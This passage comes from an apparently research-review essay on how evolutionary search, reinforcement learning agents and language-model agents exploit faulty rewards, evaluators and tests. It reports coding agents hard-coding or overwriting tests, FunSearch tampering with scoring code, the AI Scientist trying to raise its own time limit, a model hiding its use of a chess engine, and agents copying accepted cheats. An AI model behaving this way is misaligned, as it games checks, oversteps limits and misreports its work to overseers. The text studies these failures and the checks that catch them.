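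The two methods also change the model very differently. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model of about 4 billion parameters on four tasks in turn. Accuracy on the tasks was similar, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far, in a direction almost unrelated to GRPO's. Most of this movement was a random walk through directions that hardly affect the task. If α is the step size, d the number of parameters, T the number of steps and N the number of altered copies, the expected distance is:

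√(α²dT / N)

With α = 0.00075, d = 4 billion, T = 100 and N = 30, the formula gives 87 after the first task and 173 after four tasks. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28 and 173.00.

The extra movement did some harm. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent with the evolution strategy but rose slightly with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, however, the evolution strategy gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Abdi's team also found that the evolution strategy kept weakening an earlier ability after progress on the new task had stopped. Two methods can therefore reach the same score on the new task but have different side effects, which that score doesn't measure.

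### Selection and reinforcement learning against one reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared selection with reinforcement learning when both optimised the same imperfect score. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and use its output as the reward. Collecting enough human judgements to measure the model's errors would have been expensive, so the team used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised against the smaller ones and checked the results with the gold model.

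The selection method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It resembles a single generation of evolution without inheritance. The team measured how far each method moved the model's behaviour from its starting point with d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The gold scores followed these curves:

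best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. With both methods, the true score rises and then falls as optimisation continues. The best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. The team chose the first formula from data with n up to 1,000, then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

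Reinforcement learning had to move the model much further than the other method to produce the same gain or the same damage. This is partly because the measure of distance includes changes that don't affect the score. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal scores from the smaller reward model, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and a larger language model did not exploit the reward noticeably more.

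Under the mild form of Goodhart's law, a higher score still means a higher expected value. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that another kind of error must have caused the decline, probably one that arose when optimisation produced answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much the amount of preference data matters. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

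√min(log M, K)

More optimisation stops helping once its amount, K, exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. More data helps, but very slowly. In this idealised model, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons, because log M has to quadruple. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula fitted both best-of-n sampling and an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues did not test ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the network itself.

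### How much of the parameter space a solution fills

Watson's robots may have evolved to spin partly because so many of the possible genomes produced spinning. Gradient descent might have a similar bias, even though it doesn't choose parameters at random. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this by training up to a million networks to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, until each network classified all 10,000 training images correctly. They then recorded each network's answers on 100 new images and treated each distinct pattern of answers as a different solution.

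They compared how often training produced each solution with how often it would appear if someone drew parameters at random and kept only the networks that fitted the training images. They approximated the second figure because drawing such networks directly would take far too long. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible solutions, a few tens accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and the two probabilities for each of these usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The common solutions were also simple and accurate, in line with the bias toward simple outputs in other systems.

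Mingard and colleagues conclude that the way parameters map to behaviour matters more than gradient descent, which adds smaller effects. Their tests were small, with two possible answers and at most 100 new items. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) found that networks that only memorised their training data filled less of the parameter space than those that generalised. The paper describes this result as broadly consistent with the idea but calls for more research.

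Networks with the same outputs can differ internally. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compared networks that people had evolved on Picbreeder with networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same images. The evolved networks tended to have separate parts for separate features of the image. In the trained networks, information about a single feature was scattered and mixed with information about unrelated features. If this is common, correct outputs are weak evidence that a network will respond sensibly to a change.

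But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients. The Picbreeder users had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting, while the trained networks had to copy a finished image. Either the search history or the update rule could explain the difference. Separating the two would require evolving networks toward fixed images and comparing their internal structure with that of the others.

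### Counting arguments and analogies with evolution

Some researchers argue that training is likely to give an AI system unintended goals, because many goals would produce good behaviour during training and only a few of those are intended. In their 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise.

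Mingard's experiment strongly supports this objection. All 2¹⁰⁰ solutions fit the training images perfectly, and more than half of them get between 47 and 53 of the 100 new images wrong. Fewer than one in a trillion trillion make three errors or fewer. The trained networks averaged about two errors, although someone counting solutions would have expected them to do no better than guessing.

Critics, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that this counts the wrong things, because a solution that fills a large part of the parameter space should count for more than one that fills a tiny part. Mingard's results support this reply too, since a count weighted this way predicted what training found. So the objection defeats a simple count of possible goals but not a weighted one. But a weighted count requires an estimate of how much of the parameter space unintended goals fill,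 and results on digit recognition can't provide one.

In 2023, Pope made a separate objection to analogies with human evolution. Evolution selected genomes, which build brains that learn during a lifetime, so it could not directly set what a person learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts the trained network itself. On this view, the fact that people pursue goals other than having as many descendants as possible is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce.

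One reply is that the case for expecting exploits doesn't depend on the analogy. For example, the proof that imperfect world models are exploitable assumes nothing about the search method. Pope's objection also hardly applies to most experiments with evolved controllers and programs, because the genome specified the behaviour directly. However, none of those experiments started with a pretrained network.

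## Unintended strategies in agents trained by gradient descent

The list of features that might make a surprise more likely came from evolutionary experiments, so it needs testing on other kinds of systems. Dharna and colleagues describe many such systems in their 2026 collection. Of its 26 cases, 16 are new accounts from the researchers involved, and 10 come from published papers, posts and interviews.

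The collection is an imperfect test. Its editors picked the cases by hand and asked especially for stories of behaviour that might seem unsafe, so it can't show whether exploits outnumber valid unexpected solutions. Five of the cases also use evolutionary search, and two of those, the evolved radio and the Doom players that exploited a learned model, were already in the table of features. The cases below all involve gradient descent, although one also borrows from evolutionary search.

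### Moving without feet and surfing on boxes

In a standard test for learning algorithms, a simulated humanoid has to walk forward as fast as possible. The simulator normally ends the attempt if the torso drops too low, which saves computing time and makes it easier to tell which earlier actions were good. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed this rule. Their algorithm improves controllers by gradient descent, but it also looks for gaits that differ in how much of the time each foot touches the ground. The team thought a gait with no foot contact was impossible. But the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

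Dharna and colleagues see the similarity to the elbow-walking robot as evidence that evolution and reinforcement learning routinely find the same exploits. But both experiments searched for diverse gaits and described each gait by its foot contact, which amounts to asking for one that doesn't use the feet. They are therefore stronger evidence about searching for diversity than about ordinary reinforcement learning. Since Batra's team wanted diverse gaits, its result is also better described as a valid but unexpected solution than as an exploit.

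A hide-and-seek experiment more closely resembles the simulator exploits. Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents in a simulated playground with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The first version had no outer boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. The hiders then learned to block doorways with boxes, and the seekers learned to climb over walls with ramps. The researchers had hoped for this kind of inventiveness.

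Later strategies relied on the simulated physics. Hiders found that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would pass through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. This resembles the collision faults that Sims's jumpers and Cheney's soft robots exploited. Seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. A person standing on a box has nothing outside it to push against, but these agents could apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. Surfing therefore depended on a movement rule whose consequences nobody had worked out, and required no numerical error.

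As in Tierra, each strategy was useful because of what the other side had already learned. The seekers had little reason to surf until the hiders began locking the ramps in place.

A training method called PAIRED shows how learning agents can also undermine a test. It trains two agents together with a third network that designs their tasks. The designer's reward is:

reward = first agent's score − second agent's score

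This is meant to produce tasks that are possible but that the second agent can't yet do. In a robotics experiment, the designer controlled physical forces on the agents' bodies and used them to make the task easy for the first agent and much harder for the second. The difference in scores no longer measured anything useful. The researchers never fully worked out how the designer told the two agents apart.

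### Rewards that an agent can collect repeatedly

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

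The StarCraft II agents learned a similar strategy. Each agent controlled one unit in a small battle and earned reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. Some enemies' shields recover over time, so the agents damaged the shields, waited for them to recover and damaged them again. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 60 of shield, killing it at once earns 160 points. Each time the agents let the shield recover fully and deplete it again, they earn another 60, and they can still kill the enemy at the end.

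Peter Whidden rewarded an agent in the game *Pokémon Red* for reaching screens unlike any it had seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent stayed in the first town, where the animated flowers and water kept producing screens different enough to count as new. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map. Novelty search has the same weakness when the description of a behaviour includes irrelevant details.

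DeepMind (2020) explains that rewards for intermediate steps can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Such a reward pays for the change in some measure of progress, written Φ. Leaving aside any discount on later rewards, it is:

reward = Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

If an agent returns to an earlier situation, these rewards add up to zero. The StarCraft agents would gain 60 points for wearing down a shield and lose 60 when it recovered. A boat rewarded for its progress around the course would gain nothing by circling. DeepMind describes the CoastRunners targets as an added intermediate reward, but OpenAI describes them as the game's own scoring system.

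The StarCraft agents also learned to avoid fighting by leaving the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought well. Rewards rose, so training seemed to be succeeding until the researchers watched the battles. They changed the boundary so that the built-in player could not take over. Dharna and colleagues place this exploit after the fix for the shields, but Jakob Foerster, who supplied the story, places it in the first experiments.

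### Judging by appearance

OpenAI suggested that a little human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. An experiment in which people supplied the reward shows that this remedy has limits. A person repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot hand and chose the one in which the hand came closer to grasping an object. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the robot learned to hold its hand in front of the object, where from the camera's angle it looked like a grasp. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

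The person always watched from the same angle, so the trick worked every time. It was probably also easier to learn than a real grasp, which takes precise control of the fingers.

An exploit of this kind needs neither reinforcement learning nor a human judge. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) studied networks that turn aerial photos into maps and back again. If F is the network that makes the map and G the one that restores the photo, part of the training error is:

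error = difference between x and G(F(x))

Here x is the original photo. Other networks check that the maps look real. A real map leaves out most of a photo's detail, so perfect restoration should be impossible. But F learned to hide the detail in the map as a faint pattern that G learned to read. Dharna and colleagues describe a white roof with black dots that was plain grey on the map, but the dots reappeared in the restored photo.

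An image of 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel can hide 196,608 bits, or about 24 kilobytes, if each value changes by at most one step out of 256. That is roughly the size of a compressed photo with the same dimensions.

Gradient descent is well suited to finding this exploit. Random mutation would have to change both networks in matching ways, whereas backpropagation passes through G into F, so it calculates how each faint change to the map would affect the restored photo. Each extra detail recovered in the photo lowers the error slightly, so training can build up the code gradually.

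### A fusion reactor's coils

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a hot plasma in place. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a single network in a simulator to control all 19 coils of a research reactor in Switzerland. They then ran it on the real reactor without further training. In their first main test, the plasma's outline was off by an average of 0.75 cm, within their 2 cm target.

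The team guarded against the reality gap much as Jakobi did. They varied the plasma's properties within ranges measured in earlier experiments. They also stopped the simulation, with a large penalty, whenever it entered conditions it was known to model badly or exceeded an operating limit, such as the maximum current in a coil. Otherwise, they kept the reward as loose as possible so that the algorithm could find its own solutions.

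Martin Riedmiller, one of the researchers, described a drawback of this freedom in an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote. One controller stabilised the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. The plasma physicists were surprised that it worked at all, and asked the team not to do it again in case something broke. The team removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain. Varying the simulator could not have prevented this, because nobody had written down the requirement to avoid strain.

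The same freedom also produced legitimate solutions. When Degrave and colleagues asked only for a steady position and current, the controller made the plasma less elongated, which removed its tendency to drift up or down. Some controllers also combined two groups of coils that engineers usually keep separate. It is unclear whether that is the behaviour Riedmiller described.

### Exploits that appear as agents become more capable

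In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether better agents exploit their rewards more, which anecdotes can't show. They designed nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin and playing an Atari game. They trained agents on these rewards and separately measured how well each agent met the intended goal, which they called the true reward. Within each task, the largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

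For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. For four of those five, it fell suddenly at a certain size, when the agents switched to a different strategy.

One of these sudden changes occurred in a task where cars join a motorway. The goal was to keep journey times short, but the reward measured the average speed of all the cars. Small networks let their car join, which slowed the others a little, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway and one is waiting to join. If the new car joins at 25 metres per second and the others slow to 28, the average is 27.9. If the new car stops and the others continue at 30, the average rises to 28.6, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

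Two of the five declines depend heavily on how one defines the goal. In the pandemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because early restrictions are politically damaging. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, and the true reward was based on the patient's costs. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger networks used enough extra insulin to raise the total cost, but many patients would accept that for the lower health risk.

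Increases in capability other than model size also lowered the true reward: longer training in the Atari game, finer control of the cars and, to a small extent, more testing for infection. In all but one of the settings checked, the faulty reward still rose and fell with the true reward, even among the situations that trained agents reached.

The Atari game *Riverraid* provided a clear counterexample. One reward favoured surviving for a long time while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints, so they improved on both rewards. Some agents, however, found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

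Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad strategies by comparing each agent's actions with those of a trusted smaller network. They tested three detectors on five faulty rewards. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The best scores were about 89 per cent, but every detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one reward.

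These agents were small networks trained from scratch, and Gao and colleagues did not find the same effect of size in language models.

### Stronger search and prior knowledge

More recent agents often start with knowledge from pretraining or get guidance from a pretrained model. Dharna and colleagues argue that this strengthens exploits instead of removing them. Their two most relevant cases support different conclusions.

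The first comes from NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game. *Motif* (2023) trained an agent with a reward based on a language model's judgements of which game messages indicate progress. For example, the language model ranked a message about a staircase above one about solid stone. One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon. Earlier methods had often failed, but this agent succeeded 40 per cent of the time.

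The researchers then found that the agent was staying on the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mould, then killed and ate it, which made the game's character hallucinate. During a hallucination, every monster's appearance keeps changing at random. When a monster next to the character happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete.

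This is easier than it sounds. Suppose one monster stays beside the character and takes on one of 400 equally likely appearances each turn. The chance that it looks like the Oracle at least once is 63 per cent after 400 turns and 92 per cent after 1,000.

The researchers suspected that the language model's guidance had made the agent explore more widely and so reach rarer parts of the game. If so, the fault was always there, but earlier agents were too weak to find it. That would fit the results of Pan and colleagues, but it is still a hypothesis about a single case.

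The second case is from Minecraft, where players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI pretrained a network to imitate human players from a large collection of online videos, then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for obtaining useful items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use this phantom item, but the reward program counted it. The agent collected rewards for phantom crafting tables and never learned to make a wooden pickaxe, which requires a real table.

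A version of the network trained on only the first few minutes of human games did not get stuck on this strategy. Players nearly always make real crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes, so the researchers suspected that this version already strongly tended to craft properly. An agent that often makes a real table soon discovers the larger rewards for better tools, which make phantom items a poor choice.

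The comparison is unusually informative because the game and the fault in its reward stayed the same. The more specialised network had learned from a narrower range of play, yet it avoided the exploit. This suggests that whether a network uses the exploit depends on which behaviours pretraining makes common, rather than on how much the network has seen.

### How well the feature list did

Like the earlier table, this one applies five of the seven features to the main cases. It omits the number and diversity of candidates and the expressiveness of the representation. An ordinary game rule counts as an unlisted resource if the designers overlooked how an agent could use it. A question mark again means that nobody measured which solution was easier to reach.

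| Case | Incomplete score | Easy route | Unlisted resource | Unvarying tests | Other adapting agents | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid that moved on its hips | No | ? | No | No | No | Appeared when the height rule was removed |
| Seekers that surfed on boxes | No | ? | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
| Boat that circled | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | No | None reported |
| StarCraft agents that let shields recover | Yes | ? | Yes | No | No | A patch stopped it |
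| StarCraft agents that left the area | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | A new boundary rule stopped it |
| Pokémon player that watched flowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | A higher threshold stopped it |
| Hand that seemed to grasp | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Depth cues stopped it |
| Maps with hidden photos | Yes | ? | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
| Fusion controller that strained the reactor | Yes | ? | No | No | No | Removing the coils stopped it |
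| NetHack player that hallucinated | No | ? | Yes | No | No | None reported |
| Minecraft player with phantom items | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Another pretrained network avoided it |

Ten of the 11 cases have an incomplete score or an unlisted resource. The exception is the humanoid, which, like the elbow-walking robot, had none of the five features. This pattern only weakly supports the list, because it relies on hindsight and there are no uneventful experiments for comparison. The successful fixes are better evidence of what caused each exploit.

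The evolutionary experiments gave strong evidence for the role of unvarying tests, but such tests appear in only two of these cases. Most of these agents were trained and tested in the same game or simulator, so their strategies did not have to work anywhere else.

The list also leaves out what a system has learned before the search begins. In Minecraft, this prior learning determined whether the agent used the exploit. Evolutionary searches usually start from random genomes, so the earlier cases gave little reason to include prior learning in the list.

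Unlike the anecdotes, the count by Pan and colleagues includes uneventful results. All nine of their rewards were faulty by design, but four caused no decline as the networks grew. The type of fault may matter. Four rewards included the right quantities but gave them the wrong weights, and only one of these led to a decline. The other five measured a different quantity or only part of the road network, and four of those led to a decline. If the type of fault made no difference, a split at least this strong in the same direction would still occur about one time in six, so nine rewards are too few to settle the question.

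## When language models write or learn the solutions

Language models start with far more prior learning than the Minecraft network did. Researchers can have a model write the new variants in an evolutionary algorithm, or have it work on the task itself as an agent that runs commands and edits files over many steps. In both cases, the model's prior learning guides the changes, and the designers can state rules in words.

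### A language model in place of mutation

Language-model-guided evolution keeps the evolutionary loop but uses a language model to write the variants. FunSearch, a 2023 Google DeepMind system, applied this to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line. FunSearch evolves a short program that gives each point a priority, and a fixed routine uses the priorities to build the set. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the loop that later systems share.

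1. An archive holds programs and their scores, starting with a program that the researchers supply.
2. The algorithm picks one or more parents from the archive, favouring high scores.
3. It writes a prompt that contains the parents' code, a description of the problem and a request for an improvement.
4. The language model replies with a changed program.
5. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
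6. The algorithm stores the program and its score, then returns to the second step.

Many systems also split the archive into "islands", populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. This keeps one early success from taking over the whole search.

### What changes when variation isn't blind

Blind mutation usually reaches a complicated change through small steps, each of which has to survive selection. Suppose an exploit needs one particular line of 40 characters, drawn from a set of 95. Random typing would produce that line about once in 10⁷⁹ attempts. If a language model wrote an equivalent line in 1 of every 1,000 programs (an invented figure) because human programmers often write such lines, the search would need only about 1,000 programs. Genetic programming does better than random typing because it mutates whole operations, but it can use only the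 operations its designer included.

Valid solutions benefit in the same way, though they don't always depend on knowledge of the subject. Alex Novikov, one of FunSearch's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the models FunSearch used had no advanced knowledge of cap sets. He credited the result to hill climbing, in which better programs are built up gradually.

A language model also tends to repeat itself. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compared two ways of searching on five tasks. One was the ordinary loop, which shows the model its recent programs, and the other asked the model to improve the same starting program many times independently. Programs in the loop grew more alike as the search went on, while the independent attempts were more varied. Forcing more variety into the loop did not reliably raise the final score, which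 depended more on how good the early programs were.

The number of candidates tested is also a less reliable measure of the effort put into a search. Ishibashi and colleagues built Vesper, in which a coding agent reads files, runs tests and corrects its mistakes before it submits a program. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. Vesper tested about 450 programs and reached a sum of 2.636. With the same model and the same limit on the amount of text processed, OpenEvolve, which requests each program in a single reply, tested about 1,500 and reached 2.541.

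### Exploits in the scoring code

Novikov also gave Dharna and colleagues a list of FunSearch's exploits. Some programs changed their own inputs or variables elsewhere in the software. Others returned complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary ones, or lists of identical values that triggered unusual cases in the score. FunSearch also found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match, much as GenProg deleted the files that held its correct answers. Novikov thinks searches for code are probably more prone to such exploits than searches for more restricted objects, because the evaluator has to run whatever the model writes.

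Some exploits don't need a language model's knowledge. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved rules for saving memory in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text it has processed, and each rule determined which ones to keep. One rewrite deleted the few characters of code that limited how many results the program kept, a change blind mutation could easily have made. The program therefore kept everything, lost no information and got an artificially high score.

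The evaluator had measured accuracy without checking the length of the output. Poudel and colleagues added a check that the program returns a permitted number of entries, with no repeats and none out of range. A program that fails is now invalid and gets no score. They treat every exploit as a sign that the evaluator lacks a check.

An exploit that Sakarvadia and colleagues found is much harder to imagine arising blindly. The task was to plan cheap data transfers between cloud services, and the score was:

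score = 1 / (1 + cost in dollars)

The scores of genuine programs levelled off at about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Some programs scored above 0.015, which corresponds to a cost below $66. One of these searched the software running it for the evaluator's functions and tried to use them to test many plans and submit the best.

Sakarvadia and colleagues found the exploits by reading programs, then discarded every result above 0.015. This filter relies on a ceiling that they observed but did not prove. It would keep an exploit that scored 0.012 and discard a real breakthrough that scored 0.02.

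### When the judge is a model

Some goals are hard to check with ordinary code, so researchers use another model as the evaluator. Dharna and colleagues describe two cases in which the search exploited the evaluator. Both used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best candidate of each kind.

ACES generates programming puzzles with two language models. The first writes a puzzle meant to require certain skills from a list of ten, and the second labels the skills the puzzle actually requires. The label determines where the puzzle goes in the archive, which has a place for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of skills. In a test that began with only three puzzles, the first model started adding comments that named skills the code didn't use. The second model repeated those claims in its labels, so the archive filled up with simple puzzles that looked varied. The researchers solved this by showing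 the second model only the code.

Rainbow Teaming searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weakness. Its fitness function was a classifier's estimate of the probability that an answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. As in the Doom experiment with a learned model, the search had moved to cases unlike the evaluator's training data. A judge that compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time was harder to exploit.

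### Denying exploits any offspring

In Vesper, after a program gets its score, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. A program flagged as an exploit can't become a parent, so the exploit can't spread by inheritance.

The circle task makes some exploits easy to recognise. The circles' total area cannot exceed the area of the square, so π times the sum of the squared radii is at most 1. For a given total area, the radii add up to the most when all 26 are equal. Therefore:

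sum of radii ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any higher score must be false. The table shows Vesper's results when its agents could not consult a record of earlier attempts.

| Model | Check for exploits | Programs tested | Flagged | Highest score recorded | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.636 | 2.636 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | 452 | – | Over 10 billion | 2.636 |
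| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.627 | 2.627 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | 110 | – | 2.636 | 2.636 |

The best valid scores with the larger model don't show that the check improved the search, although Ishibashi and colleagues write that it did. When agents could consult the record, the check flagged 16.6 per cent of the larger model's programs, and the best valid score was slightly lower with the check. Checking uses part of the budget, so the search tests fewer programs. Each setting had only two runs, which is too few to detect a small benefit.

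The unchecked search did surprisingly well. Vesper takes 70 per cent of its parents from the top fifth of scorers, so a program scoring 10 billion should be chosen repeatedly. One possible explanation is that an agent can remove an exploit when it rewrites a program, whereas blind mutation would rarely remove it cleanly.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude from a comparison of two models that more capable models produce more exploits, but access to the evaluator may matter as much as capability. Vesper's agents could read and run the evaluation code. When OpenEvolve used the same model, GPT-5.2-codex, to write programs in single replies, it recorded no impossible scores in about 1,500 programs.

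### How often agents exploit their tests

An agent that works on a task directly can have the same kind of access. The AI Scientist, a system that writes and runs its own machine learning experiments, had a two-hour limit for each experiment. Dharna and colleagues report that when one experiment ran out of time, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making its code faster.

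Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) report rates as well as examples in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and put most of the tests in a file the agents could read and edit. Nine problems had faulty tests, for instance ones that accepted only one of several correct answers. The table shows how many solutions contained ready-made answers to particular tests, an exploit known as hard-coding.

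| Agent and model | 145 clear problems | 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 1 (0.7%) | 4 (44%) |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 (2.1%) | 3 (33%) |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 2 (22%) |

Gemini also altered the testing script on one clear problem, although its solution was correct. Claude Sonnet 4 gave many partial solutions, such as programs that worked for small inputs and guessed for large ones. Gabor and colleagues counted these separately and found them on 21 per cent of clear problems. Three of the partial solutions passed even the tests hidden from the agents.

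Nine ambiguous problems are too few to estimate rates precisely, but the gap between the columns is large. On some of these problems an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. A further comparison of ten models found no significant trend over time, although exploits became rarer in successive Anthropic reasoning models.

Models that earn little reward from honest solutions during training can develop new exploits. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, used reinforcement learning to train two small language models on medium and hard programming problems. The models could overwrite the function that tested their code, though no prompt suggested it. At first they often wrote new tests, but their own code failed those too. After about ten training steps they mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they replaced the tests with lines that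 only printed a message, and this exploit became dominant. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions with each model.

Wu and Tang then varied how much reward the models could earn honestly. When the problems were easier, one model kept solving them and never returned to the exploit, but the other solved fewer and did return to it. They also capped the number of correct solutions that counted in each training step, and the lower the cap, the sooner the exploit became dominant. This is better causal evidence than EvilGenie's comparison because the fault in the evaluator stayed the same throughout.

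### What a written rule changes

Unlike a blind search, a language model can read a rule. In *OPAL*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference that makes. They asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 to improve collections of computer-checked mathematical proofs, for example by making them shorter. A quick way to shorten a collection is to delete a theorem, so they wrote rules about what had to remain.

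The agent attempted the same 30 tasks under three conditions. In the first, it was not given the rules, and the score measured only improvement. Of the 27 accepted results, 13 (48 per cent) broke the rules, mostly by deleting material, as GenProg's repairs often did. In the second, the agent could read the rules but the score still did not account for them, and only 2 of 27 accepted results (7 per cent) broke them. In the third, a checker outside the agent's reach enforced the rules, so none of the 26 accepted results could break them.

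Simply stating the rules therefore removed most of the violations, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Enforcement was still useful because the remaining false improvements looked like real ones.

A small chess test suggests that a few words in a prompt can be enough to lead a model to use outside help. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra played against a strong chess program. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. The model could access a chess engine and used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It never mentioned the engine in its final reports.

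Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning. The definition did not forbid the engine, but the model didn't use it in any of five games and lost them all. Hoang also tried 41 other wordings and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. With three of these wordings, the model never used the engine. It used the engine in one game with the fourth wording and in three games with the fifth. With samples this small, a wording that led the model to use the engine in a quarter of games would still produce ten games without it about once in 18 attempts.

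Hoang argues that, in the original result, the model may have read an ambiguous instruction differently rather than deliberately violating it. That matters for judging the model's intentions, but not for deciding whether the 19 wins were exploits. If the goal was to measure how well the model plays chess, those wins had the same defect as the tic-tac-toe wins of the network that crashed its opponents. A reader's comment on the post objects that someone who uses such a system needs to know the right wording before asking. Hoang could try 41 wordings because the use of an engine was easy to detect.

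### When the record shows that cheating works

An explicit rule can also lose its effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, but agents could instead submit correct code or report the fault. Agents based on GPT-5.6-luna broke the rule 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone.

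Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work. Of the agents who saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The effect appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

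Adding a single sentence to the instructions could weaken the ban on cheating. With no earlier work to copy, 4 of 68 agents cheated. When the instructions kept the ban but added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 did. The new sentence described what the evaluator would reward. A warning from an honest teammate reduced cheating to 20 per cent when the record did not show whether a cheat had been accepted, but 82 per cent still cheated after the same warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted.

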